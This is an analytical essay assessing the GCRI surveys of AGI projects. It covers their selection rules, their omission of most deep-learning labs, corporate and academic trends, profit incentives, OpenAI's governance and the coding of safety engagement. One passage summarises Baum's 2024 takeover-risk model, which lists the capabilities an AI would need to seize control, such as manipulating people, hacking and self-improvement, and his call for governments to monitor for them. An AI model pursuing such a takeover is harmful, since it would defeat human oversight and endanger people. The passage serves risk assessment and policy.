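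Vicarious had looked like one of the stronger candidates. It had raised tens of millions of dollars by 2020 and planned to automate "more and more general tasks" until it reached AGI. Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, bought Vicarious for about $100 million, less than a sixth of what Google had paid for DeepMind eight years earlier. Vicarious co-founder Dileep George took a small group of researchers to DeepMind.

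People from other listed projects also joined the leading companies, so some of the projects' expertise survived even where the projects ended. Zoubin Ghahramani, a co-founder of the start-up that became Uber AI Labs, joined Google Brain, and his co-founder Kenneth Stanley went to OpenAI. Marcus Hutter had devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that assumes unlimited computing power. By 2020 he was on leave from his university to work at DeepMind.

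Several of the surviving projects now use language models that other organisations trained. John Laird, who leads Soar, and his colleagues have tested agents that query a language model about how to do an unfamiliar task and check its answers before acting. Patrick Hammer, who worked on NARS, helped connect its reasoning program to OpenAI's GPT models. GoodAI built an assistant called Charlie Mnemonic by adding long-term memory to GPT-4. In 2023 Numenta, which had spent years developing its own theory of intelligence, began selling software that runs language models efficiently on ordinary processors.

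Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984, takes the opposite approach to deep learning. His team wrote common-sense knowledge by hand, as millions of logical statements, so that the system could explain how it reached a conclusion. In 2023, shortly before Lenat died, he and Gary Marcus argued in a paper that language models could become more trustworthy if combined with a system like Cyc.

These older ideas have not necessarily failed. Language models still make errors of fact and logic, and a reasoning program that checks their output might be useful. The Thousand Brains Project, the nonprofit that took over Numenta's brain research, is still pursuing a different way for machines to learn. But none of the eleven is known to have trained a general-purpose model near the frontier, and several now depend on companies that have.

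The surveys also include a few of the projects' own forecasts. In 2011 Pei Wang, who leads NARS, suggested that it might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI, a small American company, intended to reach true AGI by 2025. Neither project has produced a system widely accepted as meeting its goal. Kimera, an Oregon company, went further, announcing in 2016 that its assistant, Nigel, was the first AGI technology ready for commercial use. The surveys record these claims without endorsing them.

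### Whether the long tail was worth listing

Fitzgerald and colleagues had a good reason to include projects that looked unlikely to succeed. Someone drafting a treaty or a safety rule needs to know which countries and kinds of institution it would have to cover. The two large corporate projects were based in Britain and the United States, while the 72 projects were based in 23 countries. A list of likely winners would have been shorter and more accurate, but it would have left out most of the countries where people said they were trying to build AGI.

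The largest project had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, and the researchers suggested that policymakers might do well to concentrate on the larger ones. That advice has held up, since the four large projects included both of the listed organisations that went on to build leading models.

The other reason for looking at small projects was that an underfunded group might get lucky and build AGI first. This has not happened so far. The survey classified 53 projects as small or small-medium. Two of these, Tencent AI Lab and Baidu Research, belonged to very large companies. None of the other 51 became a frontier developer. Anthropic and xAI started with small teams after the survey, but they quickly raised far more money than a typical small project on the list ever had.

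Six years without a success is what one would expect if such success is rare. If each of the 51 projects had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming a frontier developer by 2026, the chance that none would succeed would be 0.99 to the power of 51, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it would be only about 7 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against small projects having a chance as high as 5 per cent, but it is quite compatible with a 1 per cent chance.

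Such low odds could still justify keeping a list. If each of the 51 projects had an independent 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one succeeding would have been 40 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, and the projects' chances were not really independent, since many relied on similar ideas about the brain or about reasoning. The warning was also about the first AGI, and a group could in principle find a new method without first becoming a leader in today's models. The evidence so far gives policymakers good reason to focus mainly on large, well-funded developers, and some reason to spend a little on monitoring the rest.

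## Why the selection rule left out most deep-learning work

The leading AI models of 2026 are built with deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew how quickly the method was spreading, but they left most of the groups that used it off their list. They excluded projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless those projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI.

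The rule was easier for other kinds of project to meet. ACT-R, for example, which John Anderson leads at Carnegie Mellon University, is a theory of human thought and a framework for simulating it. Its entry cites no statement that Anderson's team wanted to build AGI. The researchers explained that some listed projects were not presented as AGI projects, but that all of them could become AGI or contribute to it. Many deep-learning groups could have made the same argument, but the rule did not admit them on that basis.

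A deep-learning project that stated the aim of building AGI could qualify even if it was tiny. The 2017 survey listed Real AI, a private company in Hong Kong that worked on the premise that deep learning could scale to AGI. It was inactive by 2020. Google Brain, one of the largest deep-learning groups in the world, is on neither survey's list.

### The three reasons

The researchers left out most deep-learning work mainly because they studied projects one at a time, and they thought the field's recent rapid growth made that too difficult. They were right about the field as a whole, since NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 alone.

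But a survey could cover the leading laboratories without covering the whole field. HackerNoon's *Frontier AI*, a blog post written before Uber closed its laboratory, names eight corporate groups: DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft Research AI, Uber AI Labs, Alibaba A.I. Labs, Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab. Its author thought many such laboratories were pursuing AGI "explicitly or implicitly". The 2020 survey has entries for six of the eight, if CommAI counts as the entry for Facebook's laboratory. It omits Google Brain and Alibaba's laboratory, although the survey team had looked into both Google and Alibaba.

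The researchers also feared that deep learning would dominate their results, leaving them with the unremarkable finding that many people were working on it. It would have distorted a single total, but they were already sorting candidates into five groups and could have added a sixth for large deep-learning laboratories, with its own figures. The findings on size would then have looked quite different, since the survey counted only four large projects in the world, two of which simulated brains.

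Their third reason was that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Some of the experts they cited had a stake in the answer. Claes Strannegård and Pei Wang, who doubted that it could, led the listed projects Animats and NARS, which both used other methods. Paul Christiano, who thought it could, was working at OpenAI by the time of the second survey.

Expert disagreement about deep learning is the weakest of the three reasons for leaving out most of that work. The surveys were meant to inform policy on a possible catastrophe, and if a good share of experts think a technology might cause one, policymakers need to know who is developing it. Experts also disagreed about brain emulation and hand-written reasoning systems, yet the surveys included those.

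### Google Brain and the transformer

Fitzgerald and colleagues listed Google Brain among their "other notable projects" as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". They knew it had done some AGI research with DeepMind but judged that it mostly worked on narrow AI. One of the papers they cited for the AGI research, by Chrisantha Fernando and others in 2017, starts from the idea that many users could train one giant neural network on the way to AGI.

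That was a reasonable description of Google Brain's published work. The group's stated mission was to make machines intelligent and improve people's lives, with no mention of AGI, and its researchers spent much of their time on particular tasks such as translating text and recognising images.

One of those tasks led to the design behind today's language models. In June 2017, five months before the first survey came out, eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain or Google Research, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced a type of neural network called the transformer. Earlier networks for language mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, so developers can spread the training over many chips and use far more text.

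"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it on translating English into German and French and on parsing the grammar of English sentences. Someone looking for AGI projects that year would have seen a better translation program. OpenAI soon used the transformer for its GPT models (the T stands for "transformer"), and most other leading developers followed.

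The surveys still get credit for listing Google, because DeepMind had an entry. But their readers would have had little idea that Google's research outside DeepMind mattered. Google Brain had contributed to Google's language models before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. Google's chatbot Bard ran on LaMDA, a model from Google's researchers outside DeepMind, when it opened to the public in March 2023.

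### Seven companies without an AGI project

The researchers searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies and found none. They called this notable, given how much money the companies had.

| Company | What the team found in 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Five laboratories, for city management, speech, vision, language and decision-making | Chief executive named AGI as its main aim in 2025 |
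| Amazon | An AI group in its cloud-computing business | Had an AGI team by 2023 |
| Apple | An AI group and a reputation for secrecy | No public AGI aim |
| Intel | Loihi, a chip that imitates networks of neurons | No public AGI aim |
| Salesforce | Einstein, an AI product for customer service | No public AGI aim |
| Sony | A research arm, Sony AI | No public AGI aim |
| Twitter | An AI group called Cortex | Became part of xAI in 2025 |

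Alibaba changed its position most clearly. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that pursuing AGI was the company's primary goal, and Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. It had been releasing Qwen language models since 2023.

Amazon put Rohit Prasad, who had run the science behind its Alexa voice assistant, in charge of an AGI team in 2023. In December 2024 it opened an AGI laboratory in San Francisco under David Luan, one of its hires from Adept. The survey's entry on Amazon includes one hint of a wider interest, a note that the company had donated computing resources to OpenAI.

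For the other companies, the search has held up fairly well. Intel had written in 2017 that general AI was still a long way off, and it has stayed mainly a chip maker. The team thought Apple might be working on AGI in secret, but no such project has come to light. (The Sony entry is odd. It calls Sony AI the research portion of Sony, then gives "not R&D" as one of the reasons for leaving it out.)

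Salesforce was a harder case because its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the team found no sign that Einstein was an attempt to do so. The entry does not mention CTRL, a language model that could write in many styles, which Socher and his colleagues had released in 2019. Socher left Salesforce in 2020 to start a search engine, so leaving the company off the list proved sensible.

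### How much a stated aim reveals

The best evidence for selecting projects by their stated aims is that OpenAI and DeepMind both announced early that they aimed to build general intelligence, and both went on to lead. When DeepMind's founders began discussing general intelligence in 2010, many AI researchers thought the subject was disreputable. A company could lose some credibility by stating this aim, so one that did was probably serious about it.

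The large corporations allow a rough test of whether a declared interest in AGI was a sign of later success. Of the six with a project on the 2020 list, all but Uber are among today's leading developers, on the broader definition used earlier. Of the seven companies in the table above, only Alibaba and Amazon are, or three if Twitter counts through xAI. Not counting Twitter as a leader, seven of the thirteen companies are leaders. If being on the list had nothing to do with later success, the chance that at least five of those seven would be on it is about 8 per cent. This calculation is not in the survey. It suggests that a declared interest in AGI was a useful sign, although a company that spent heavily on AI research was more likely both to mention AGI and to do well later.

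A single announcement could decide whether a company was listed. Tencent qualified because it had said that a program for playing a video game would help it develop AGI. Alibaba had a language technology laboratory, whose work was closer to what later became important, but it was left out because it had made no such claim. Alibaba's language models have since become more widely used than Tencent's.

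Companies also choose when to talk about AGI, and several waited until it seemed achievable. Amazon and Alibaba talked about it only after ChatGPT had become popular. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, years after its CommAI project had faded. A survey that selects projects by such statements is likely to include these companies late, when readers need it least.

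Anthropic might have failed the test. When it announced its first large investment in 2021, it said it wanted to build more capable, general and reliable AI systems but did not use the term AGI. Dario Amodei has since written that he dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI". A coder who applied the rule generously would probably have included Anthropic, but a strict one might have excluded it along with Google Brain.

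Plenty of people also used the term "AGI" without doing much work on it, such as those behind the 39 "other projects" that Fitzgerald and colleagues set apart. One of these was a small code library for handling dates and times. Three companies on Crunchbase, Cognitive Biotechnology, MetaQuants and PeakPerformance, described their products in almost the same words, as "cognitive computing" that used AGI, and none of them had a working website. Another company, AI Machine, said its assistant, Lisa, was already true AGI.

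If claiming to work on AGI had been enough for inclusion, these 39, added to the 72 active projects, would have made up 35 per cent of a list of 111. The researchers avoided this by also requiring some evidence of work on AGI. By 2020 the term was easy to add to a company profile and might attract investors, so it was a less reliable sign of such work than in 2010.

The requirement for evidence also excluded the robotics company Covariant, because the team could not find enough information about it. Covariant, whose founders included the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel, said it wanted to build "universal AI" for robots, and one founder had told an interviewer that the company was trying to work out how to build general AI for robotics. In 2024 Amazon hired Abbeel and two of the other founders, and Abbeel later took charge of research on Amazon's most advanced models.

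### Other tests available in 2020

A surveyor in 2020 could have chosen projects by what they had done instead of by their stated goals. The main ways of doing this would have produced very different lists.

| Test | Who it would have added | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Google Brain, Nvidia | Few developers published figures |
| Release of a large language model | Google Brain, Alibaba, Nvidia, Salesforce | Misses private models and other approaches |
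| Papers at leading conferences | Google Brain, many universities | Rewards quantity; might have left out OpenAI |
| Field of research | Every group in the chosen fields | Far too many to study one by one |

Information on computing power was already public. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cited an OpenAI analysis in reporting that the computing power available for AI had recently been doubling every three to four months. That analysis included estimates for several of Google's systems. A surveyor could have started from those estimates and added newer models, but the resulting list would have been short and left out almost all of the 72 projects, including some that policymakers might want to know about for other reasons.

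Everitt and colleagues also described David Jilk's argument that progress on systems that handle concepts and language could show that AGI was getting near. Jilk, who had worked on an earlier AGI project, thought an AGI would need these abilities to use human knowledge. By September 2020, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Baidu, Alibaba and Salesforce had all released language models that could be adapted to many tasks.

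This test would have added Alibaba, raising the survey's coverage from six to seven of the ten developers that then existed. It would still have left out Amazon, which had no well-known language model of its own at the time. It would also have added Salesforce and Nvidia, which are not on the list of leaders used here.

OpenAI published relatively few conference papers. It released GPT-2, its best-known language model of 2019, through its own website. Counting conference papers would have been easy, but it would have ranked dozens of universities above OpenAI, one of the two companies that mattered most.

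*China's Advanced AI Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, did select by field. It rejected the term "AGI" as ambiguous and covered machine learning, brain-inspired research, and brain-computer interfaces. Selecting by field doesn't depend on what a group says about its goals, and it suits a study of one country's research. In a worldwide survey, it would have brought in the large number of projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to avoid.

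These tests are easy to prefer now that deep learning has been so successful. Someone who picked the most popular method in 1985 would probably have chosen expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and companies lost interest in those within a few years. It was therefore sensible in 2020 to keep a range of approaches on the list. The researchers could have done that and still added about ten of the biggest deep-learning laboratories, most of which they had already looked at.

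### The researchers' caveat and Baum's later view

Fitzgerald and colleagues deserve considerable credit for warning clearly and accurately about this problem. Near the end of their report, they wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning and similar techniques, the landscape "would look substantially different" from the one they had described, with major consequences for ethics, risk and policy. They recommended research into how likely that was. They had also noticed that projects were increasingly turning to deep learning and related methods.

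Many readers may have missed this exclusion, because it appears on page 37 of a long report and not in the executive summary's paragraph on limitations. The web summary of the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues also omits it, although it does warn that the team may have missed projects and that public statements can mislead. Someone who read only the summaries would have learned that the list was incomplete, but not that it left out most deep-learning work.

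GCRI announced the second survey in its *January Newsletter* (2021) and does not seem to have published a reassessment of either survey since. Baum did return to deep learning in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), which considers whether language models could take control of the world and cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He cited the 2020 survey for the concept of AGI but then set the concept aside, because he wanted to know what a system could do, whether or not it counted as AGI.

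He listed seven characteristics that an AI system might need for a takeover. Six were abilities: increasing its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and doing economically productive work. The seventh was having dangerous goals. In his simplified model, the risk is the probability that the system could take over, multiplied by the probability that, if it could, it would do so with catastrophic results. He compared each characteristic with published evidence on the models available at the time.

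Baum concluded that those models fell well short, especially in planning. In one test he described, other researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order. It produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". He thought future language models would probably pose a low risk too, partly because of the "seemingly fundamental limitations" of deep learning.

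His evidence on abilities is out of date, since later models are much better than GPT-4 at planning, programming and hacking. His doubts about deep learning were a personal judgement, and he said that nobody should rely heavily on any one expert's opinion. He pointed out that experts were still divided and that language models had already shown abilities nobody had predicted.

Disagreement among experts was a reason the 2020 survey left out most deep learning, but four years later Baum saw it as a reason to keep watching deep learning. He recommended that governments monitor language models for signs of the seven characteristics and be ready to act more aggressively if those signs appeared. He said it would be much more worrying if existing language models did most of the leading research on new ones.

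## Testing the finding that corporations were taking over

When Baum recommended monitoring language models in 2024, companies made nearly all the important ones. The surveys had seemed to show a shift toward companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues reported in 2020 that private companies had overtaken universities as the institutions that most often ran AGI projects, and they based much of their policy advice on this finding.

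The idea that corporations were taking over AGI research combines three claims: that most projects were in companies, that the companies' share was growing, and that companies would build the leading systems. The survey's data are fairly good evidence about the first two but much weaker evidence about the third, because a count gives a one-person company the same weight as DeepMind.

### Counting the companies

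The table shows how many projects each type of institution had, with all three datasets coded under the 2020 rules.

| Type of institution | 2017 original (45 projects) | 2017 updated (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 4 | 7 |
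| Corporate share of projects | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Academic share of projects | 44% | 30% | 21% |

The counts add up to slightly more than the number of projects because three or four projects in each set had two types. The percentages and other calculations in this section do not appear in the survey report.

Companies had 45 of the 72 projects in the 2020 set. In Baum's original set, universities had 20 projects and companies had 17, but companies probably had a majority in 2017 too. When Fitzgerald and colleagues searched again for projects active that year, they found 70, of which 38 were in companies.

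The wider search therefore explains most of the apparent shift. The number of private-company projects rose by 28, from 11 in the original set to 39 in 2020. Searching again for projects active in 2017 accounted for 21 of that increase, and change between 2017 and 2020 accounted for only 7.

Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 29 were private companies. The researchers found 14 of these through Crunchbase, which yielded only private companies, and 5 through GitHub. They had no equivalent new source for universities. The second search raised the academic count for 2017 by one.

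Crunchbase and GitHub don't account for the whole shift. Of the 46 projects that the 2017 methods would have found in 2020, 25 or 26 (about 55 per cent) were corporate, still well above the 38 per cent in Baum's original set. Some of the difference is real change, and some comes from companies that Baum had missed or that had no website in 2017.

The updated 2017 set gives the best estimate of change over time. The number of private-company projects rose from 32 to 39 in three years, while the number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the academic decline was especially notable because interest in AI was growing everywhere.

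The 2020 survey attributed the decline in academic projects mainly to the departure of project leaders. University researchers had led eight of the twelve projects from the 2017 survey that were inactive by 2020. Stuart Shapiro, who co-led SNePS at Buffalo, had retired. Pat Langley had left Stanford for the University of Auckland, and Claes Strannegård had moved to Animats, another academic project on the list. Itamar Arel had left the University of Tennessee for industry. Corporate hiring therefore explains only some of these departures. Many academic projects depended on one person, and some of the remaining leaders were also close to retirement.

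The number of companies probably did grow, but a net rise of seven is small. Any projects still hidden in 2020 were quite likely start-ups, and if so, the survey understated the growth.

### Which companies came to lead

Of the 39 new projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues added, they classed 25 as small, 12 as small-medium, and two, Graphen and Sanctuary AI, as medium-sized. They warned that trends based on these projects might represent only a small part of all AGI research.

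All sixteen developers on the broad list of later leaders are companies or parts of companies. The survey was right about the sector, but the companies that gave corporations their large majority in its count did not go on to lead. Private corporations outnumbered public ones by 39 to 6 in the 2020 set, while at least ten of the sixteen leaders have publicly traded shares or belong to a company that does. Eight of these were already large public companies in 2020. The other two, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

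Data on AI models would have shown more clearly where the field was heading. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, found that universities released most of the significant machine-learning models until 2014, after which industry took over. Later editions put industry's share of notable models at about 60 per cent in 2023, nearly 90 per cent in 2024 and over 90 per cent in 2025. The figures depend on which models count as notable, and the criteria, which include record test results and wide use, favour developers with money. Even so, only a drastic change in the criteria would put universities ahead of industry.

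Industry had therefore overtaken universities in machine learning before either survey came out. Baum found more academic projects than corporate ones in 2017 partly because he started from the AGI research community, which still had many university groups working on older methods.

Counts of academic papers give a different result. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021), in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, claimed that corporate researchers in the United States had published over 50 per cent more AI papers than academics in 2018. GCRI later corrected this, saying that academics publish substantially more than corporate researchers. Universities can publish more papers than companies yet trail them in models because many papers are cheap to produce. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google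 spent as much on DeepMind as the $1.5 billion that the United States government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI.

### Why profit might draw companies in

Baum used the term "profit-R&D synergy" for circumstances in which long-term AGI research and development also brings in short-term profits. This synergy could explain the growth of corporate projects.

GCRI warned in 2017 that policy could become much more difficult if AGI research brought companies near-term gains. A company that hopes to build AGI in twenty years but can't sell anything it learns on the way needs very patient investors, and its managers will be tempted to switch to narrower products. If each stage of the research instead produces something customers will buy, the income can pay for the next stage, and other companies have a reason to join in. A rule that slows the research would then also delay next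 year's product, so the company has more to lose from regulation and more money to fight it with.

AGi3, a small company on the 2020 list, had a business of this kind. Its founder, Peter Voss, wanted to develop AGI and sell it, and the company already offered a conversational assistant called Aigo.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found only hints of profit-R&D synergy in 2020, not the massive synergies that existed for some other types of AI. Their main evidence was the growing number of private companies, which they acknowledged could also be explained by a general rise in interest in AI. The existence of more companies doesn't show that their research makes money, and the survey's seven attributes did not include sales or profits.

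Better evidence came in June 2020, while the team was collecting its data, when OpenAI announced its first commercial product, a service that let other companies use its language models over the internet. Fortune reported the same year that OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising any technology it chose to license was Microsoft, one of its investors. By then OpenAI was selling the line of models it regarded as progress towards AGI.

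### Revenue without clear profits

Sales have risen sharply since then. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026.

These are the companies' own unaudited figures. A company usually calculates annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, so a fast-growing company's figure will be higher than its actual revenue over the past year. Later in 2026, press reports put both companies' annualised revenue several times higher, but these reports relied largely on unnamed sources and are unconfirmed.

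Profit-R&D synergy also requires profit, but OpenAI was losing money in 2025. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September. Microsoft owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI, so OpenAI probably lost around $10 billion in those three months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a 2025 interview how such losses could hide a profitable business. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million to train a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion to train the next model, so it loses $800 million that year. The second model earns $2 billion in 2025, but the company spends $10 billion on a third and loses $8 billion. The first two models each earn twice their training cost, yet the company's annual losses keep growing.

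The example leaves out salaries and the cost of running the models for customers. It also assumes that each new model will earn far more than the last, and a company that spent $10 billion on a disappointing model could be in serious trouble. Without full accounts, outsiders can't tell how closely the example matches Anthropic's finances.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI has no clear path to profitability and that financial speculation has driven much of the interest in it. Baum's idea, however, concerns income from research on the way to AGI, and customers were already spending billions of dollars on products of that research when *Deep Hype* came out. The argument may still be true of AGI itself, which nobody has yet put on sale.

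According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

The evidence for synergy is now much stronger than the hints available in 2020, although it is stronger for revenue than for profit. That distinction may not matter much for attracting companies, because investors will pay for research if they expect profits later, and high sales make later profits seem more likely.

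The prediction that companies would resist restriction has been less accurate. In 2024, as predicted, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic also had much to gain from fast growth, but after securing amendments it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The next year it endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that became law.

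In June 2026, UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, described a model that may help explain why some AI leaders call for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. A catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so a company gains little protection by dropping out while others continue. It might reasonably support a rule that slowed everyone while refusing to slow down on its own. High profits could still lead it to oppose rules that it expected to hurt it more than its rivals.

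### OpenAI's changing legal form

OpenAI is a useful test of the survey's categories because it has changed its legal structure twice since it began as a nonprofit. The table applies the 2020 coding rules to each structure.

| Period | Structure | Code under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| 2019–2025 | Nonprofit controlling a company with a cap on investors' returns | Nonprofit and private corporation |
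| Since October 2025 | Nonprofit foundation controlling a public benefit corporation, without the cap | Nonprofit and private corporation |

Six projects counted as large or medium-large in both 2017 and 2020. Three of them (DeepMind, Microsoft Research AI and Vicarious) were corporate in 2017, and OpenAI became the fourth when it set up its capped-profit company in 2019. The other two were brain simulations. The whole shift towards corporations among these six therefore came from OpenAI changing its legal form.

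Fitzgerald and colleagues gave OpenAI two codes but did not apply them consistently, since they call it simply a nonprofit in their summary of the largest projects. Using both codes was sensible, but it did not show which part of OpenAI was in charge.

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The surveys would have coded OpenAI the same way before and after the crisis, although people inside and outside the company had learned a lot about the limits of the board's power.

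In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26 per cent of the shares, while Microsoft had about 27 per cent.

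The two-part code still fits this arrangement, but it doesn't record the removal of the cap on investors' returns, which is a large change for someone studying how profit affects AGI research. Under the old rules, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Ordinary shares have no such limit.

OpenAI's founders thought the legal form mattered. Elon Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of lecture slides, describes the case as a dispute about how people should build AI, argued through the law of charitable purpose and corporate control.

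Anthropic shows a different weakness in the categories. It is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of its directors. The survey's rules would probably have coded it as a private corporation, the same category as a two-person start-up. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, examined both companies' arrangements and suggested that they may not be well equipped to ensure safety. A researcher could not compare such arrangements using only a list of institution types, because the list leaves them out.

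### Review boards or corporate governance

In 2017 GCRI suggested that review boards evaluate risky research, because so many projects were academic. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had proposed such boards in 2013, modelled on those that universities use to approve research on human subjects. By 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues thought review boards had a smaller but still significant role, and they put more emphasis on corporate governance, which covers how companies are run, financed and regulated.

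The 2020 survey was right to put less emphasis on university review boards, which would have had no authority over any of the 16 leading developers. Even in 2020, they could have covered only the 15 listed projects with an academic base. They might still be useful for academic work that others could misuse, given how many papers universities publish, but they could not have been the main way of overseeing AGI research.

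Companies could set up their own review boards. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked experts about 50 possible practices for AGI developers and invited them to suggest others. Two respondents proposed some kind of internal review board. That is very little support, but respondents suggested only one other new practice twice. Several respondents also wanted developers to balance profits against benefits to society.

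GCRI followed its own advice by doing more work on companies. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* describes what nine groups could do to improve how companies handle AI. Managers, workers and investors can act from inside a company, and business partners and competitors, industry bodies, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments from outside.

The paper's examples include Google's work on Project Maven, a United States military programme for analysing drone video. Google's managers withdrew from the project in 2018 after press coverage and protests by employees. The examples also include OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse. These cases make the paper's advice much more concrete than the survey's call for attention to corporate governance.

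The paper's choice of companies was also more useful for policy than the survey's. It selected companies by their influence on AI, whereas the survey looked for a stated interest in AGI and so left out Amazon. The paper paid particular attention to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, and it concentrated on machine learning because that was the dominant form of AI. Baum helped write both publications, less than a year apart.

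However, the groups that can influence a company don't always push it in the direction outsiders would like. Google employees helped persuade managers to give up a military contract in 2018, but in 2023 OpenAI employees helped defeat a nonprofit board whose legal duty was to put the mission ahead of profit. Their shares were worth a lot of money, but many also thought the board had acted badly, so it is hard to say how much money influenced them.

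Good governance at one company may also do little to reduce the harm its competitors cause. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* presents an economic model of a developer whose funders care more about safety than profit. Even though the model assumes that AGI is risky and that safe versions are possible, the developer cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products sold by for-profit firms, because it can compete with those products only after they are released. If that is right, policymakers who take the survey's advice on corporate governance will need rules that apply to every leading developer, including those whose owners have no interest in safety.

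## Testing the record of safety engagement

Rules for every leading developer would matter less if companies took safety seriously without them. The surveys offered some evidence on this by classifying projects by their engagement on safety. They classified a project as "active" if it had dedicated safety efforts and "moderate" if it only acknowledged the problem.

| Code | 2017 original (45 projects) | 2017 updated (70 projects) | 2020 (72 projects) |
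|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Active or moderate | 38% | 39% | 42% |

All three columns follow the 2020 coding rules. The percentages and the other calculations in this section do not come from the survey report.

Fitzgerald and colleagues thought these figures were "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect of safety", though they added that some projects might work on safety without saying so. This caveat matters a lot because safety engagement was unspecified for 38 projects in 2020, more than half the total. The share of projects engaged in safety could have been anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of the 38 did any safety work, to 94 per cent, if all of them did some in private. It was probably much nearer 42 per cent, since many of the 38 were one-person projects with little to keep private,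 but there isn't enough data to be sure.

### Companies and universities

GCRI claimed in the abstract of its 2017 paper that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that academic projects had done relatively little on safety. They saw this as a reason to train academics in AGI safety and set up review boards.

The evidence was that 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45 per cent) were active or moderate in their engagement with safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 per cent). The table below breaks down those totals using the survey's individual entries.

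| Code in 2020 | Purely corporate (42 projects) | Purely academic (13 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 9 (21%) | 4 (31%) |
| Moderate | 10 (24%) | 1 (8%) |
| Dismissive | 4 (10%) | 0 |
| Unspecified | 19 (45%) | 8 (62%) |

A gap of seven percentage points between groups this small means almost nothing. If the 24 engaged projects were distributed at random among the 55, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about three times in four. This test is only a rough guide, because the survey tried to list every project rather than draw a sample. But the codes were also too uncertain to support a conclusion from so small a gap. If one more academic project had been coded as moderate, universities would have been ahead, at 46 per cent.

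Paul Rosenbloom, who leads Sigma, told an interviewer in 2013 that he doubted superhuman general intelligence was possible, but then discussed what might follow if it was. Under the survey's rules, that combination would normally make a project's safety engagement "moderate", but the researchers listed Sigma's as "unspecified".

On the word GCRI actually used in 2017, "active", the order in 2020 was the reverse of the claim. Academic projects were somewhat more likely to be active, and all four dismissive projects were private companies. One of the four was HTM, whose leader, Jeff Hawkins, had written that he saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence. (The introduction to the survey's appendix calls one of the academic projects, Leabra, moderate, while its own entry says active. The published totals fit the entry. Coding it as moderate would still leave the academic share of active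 projects at 23 per cent, slightly above the corporate share.)

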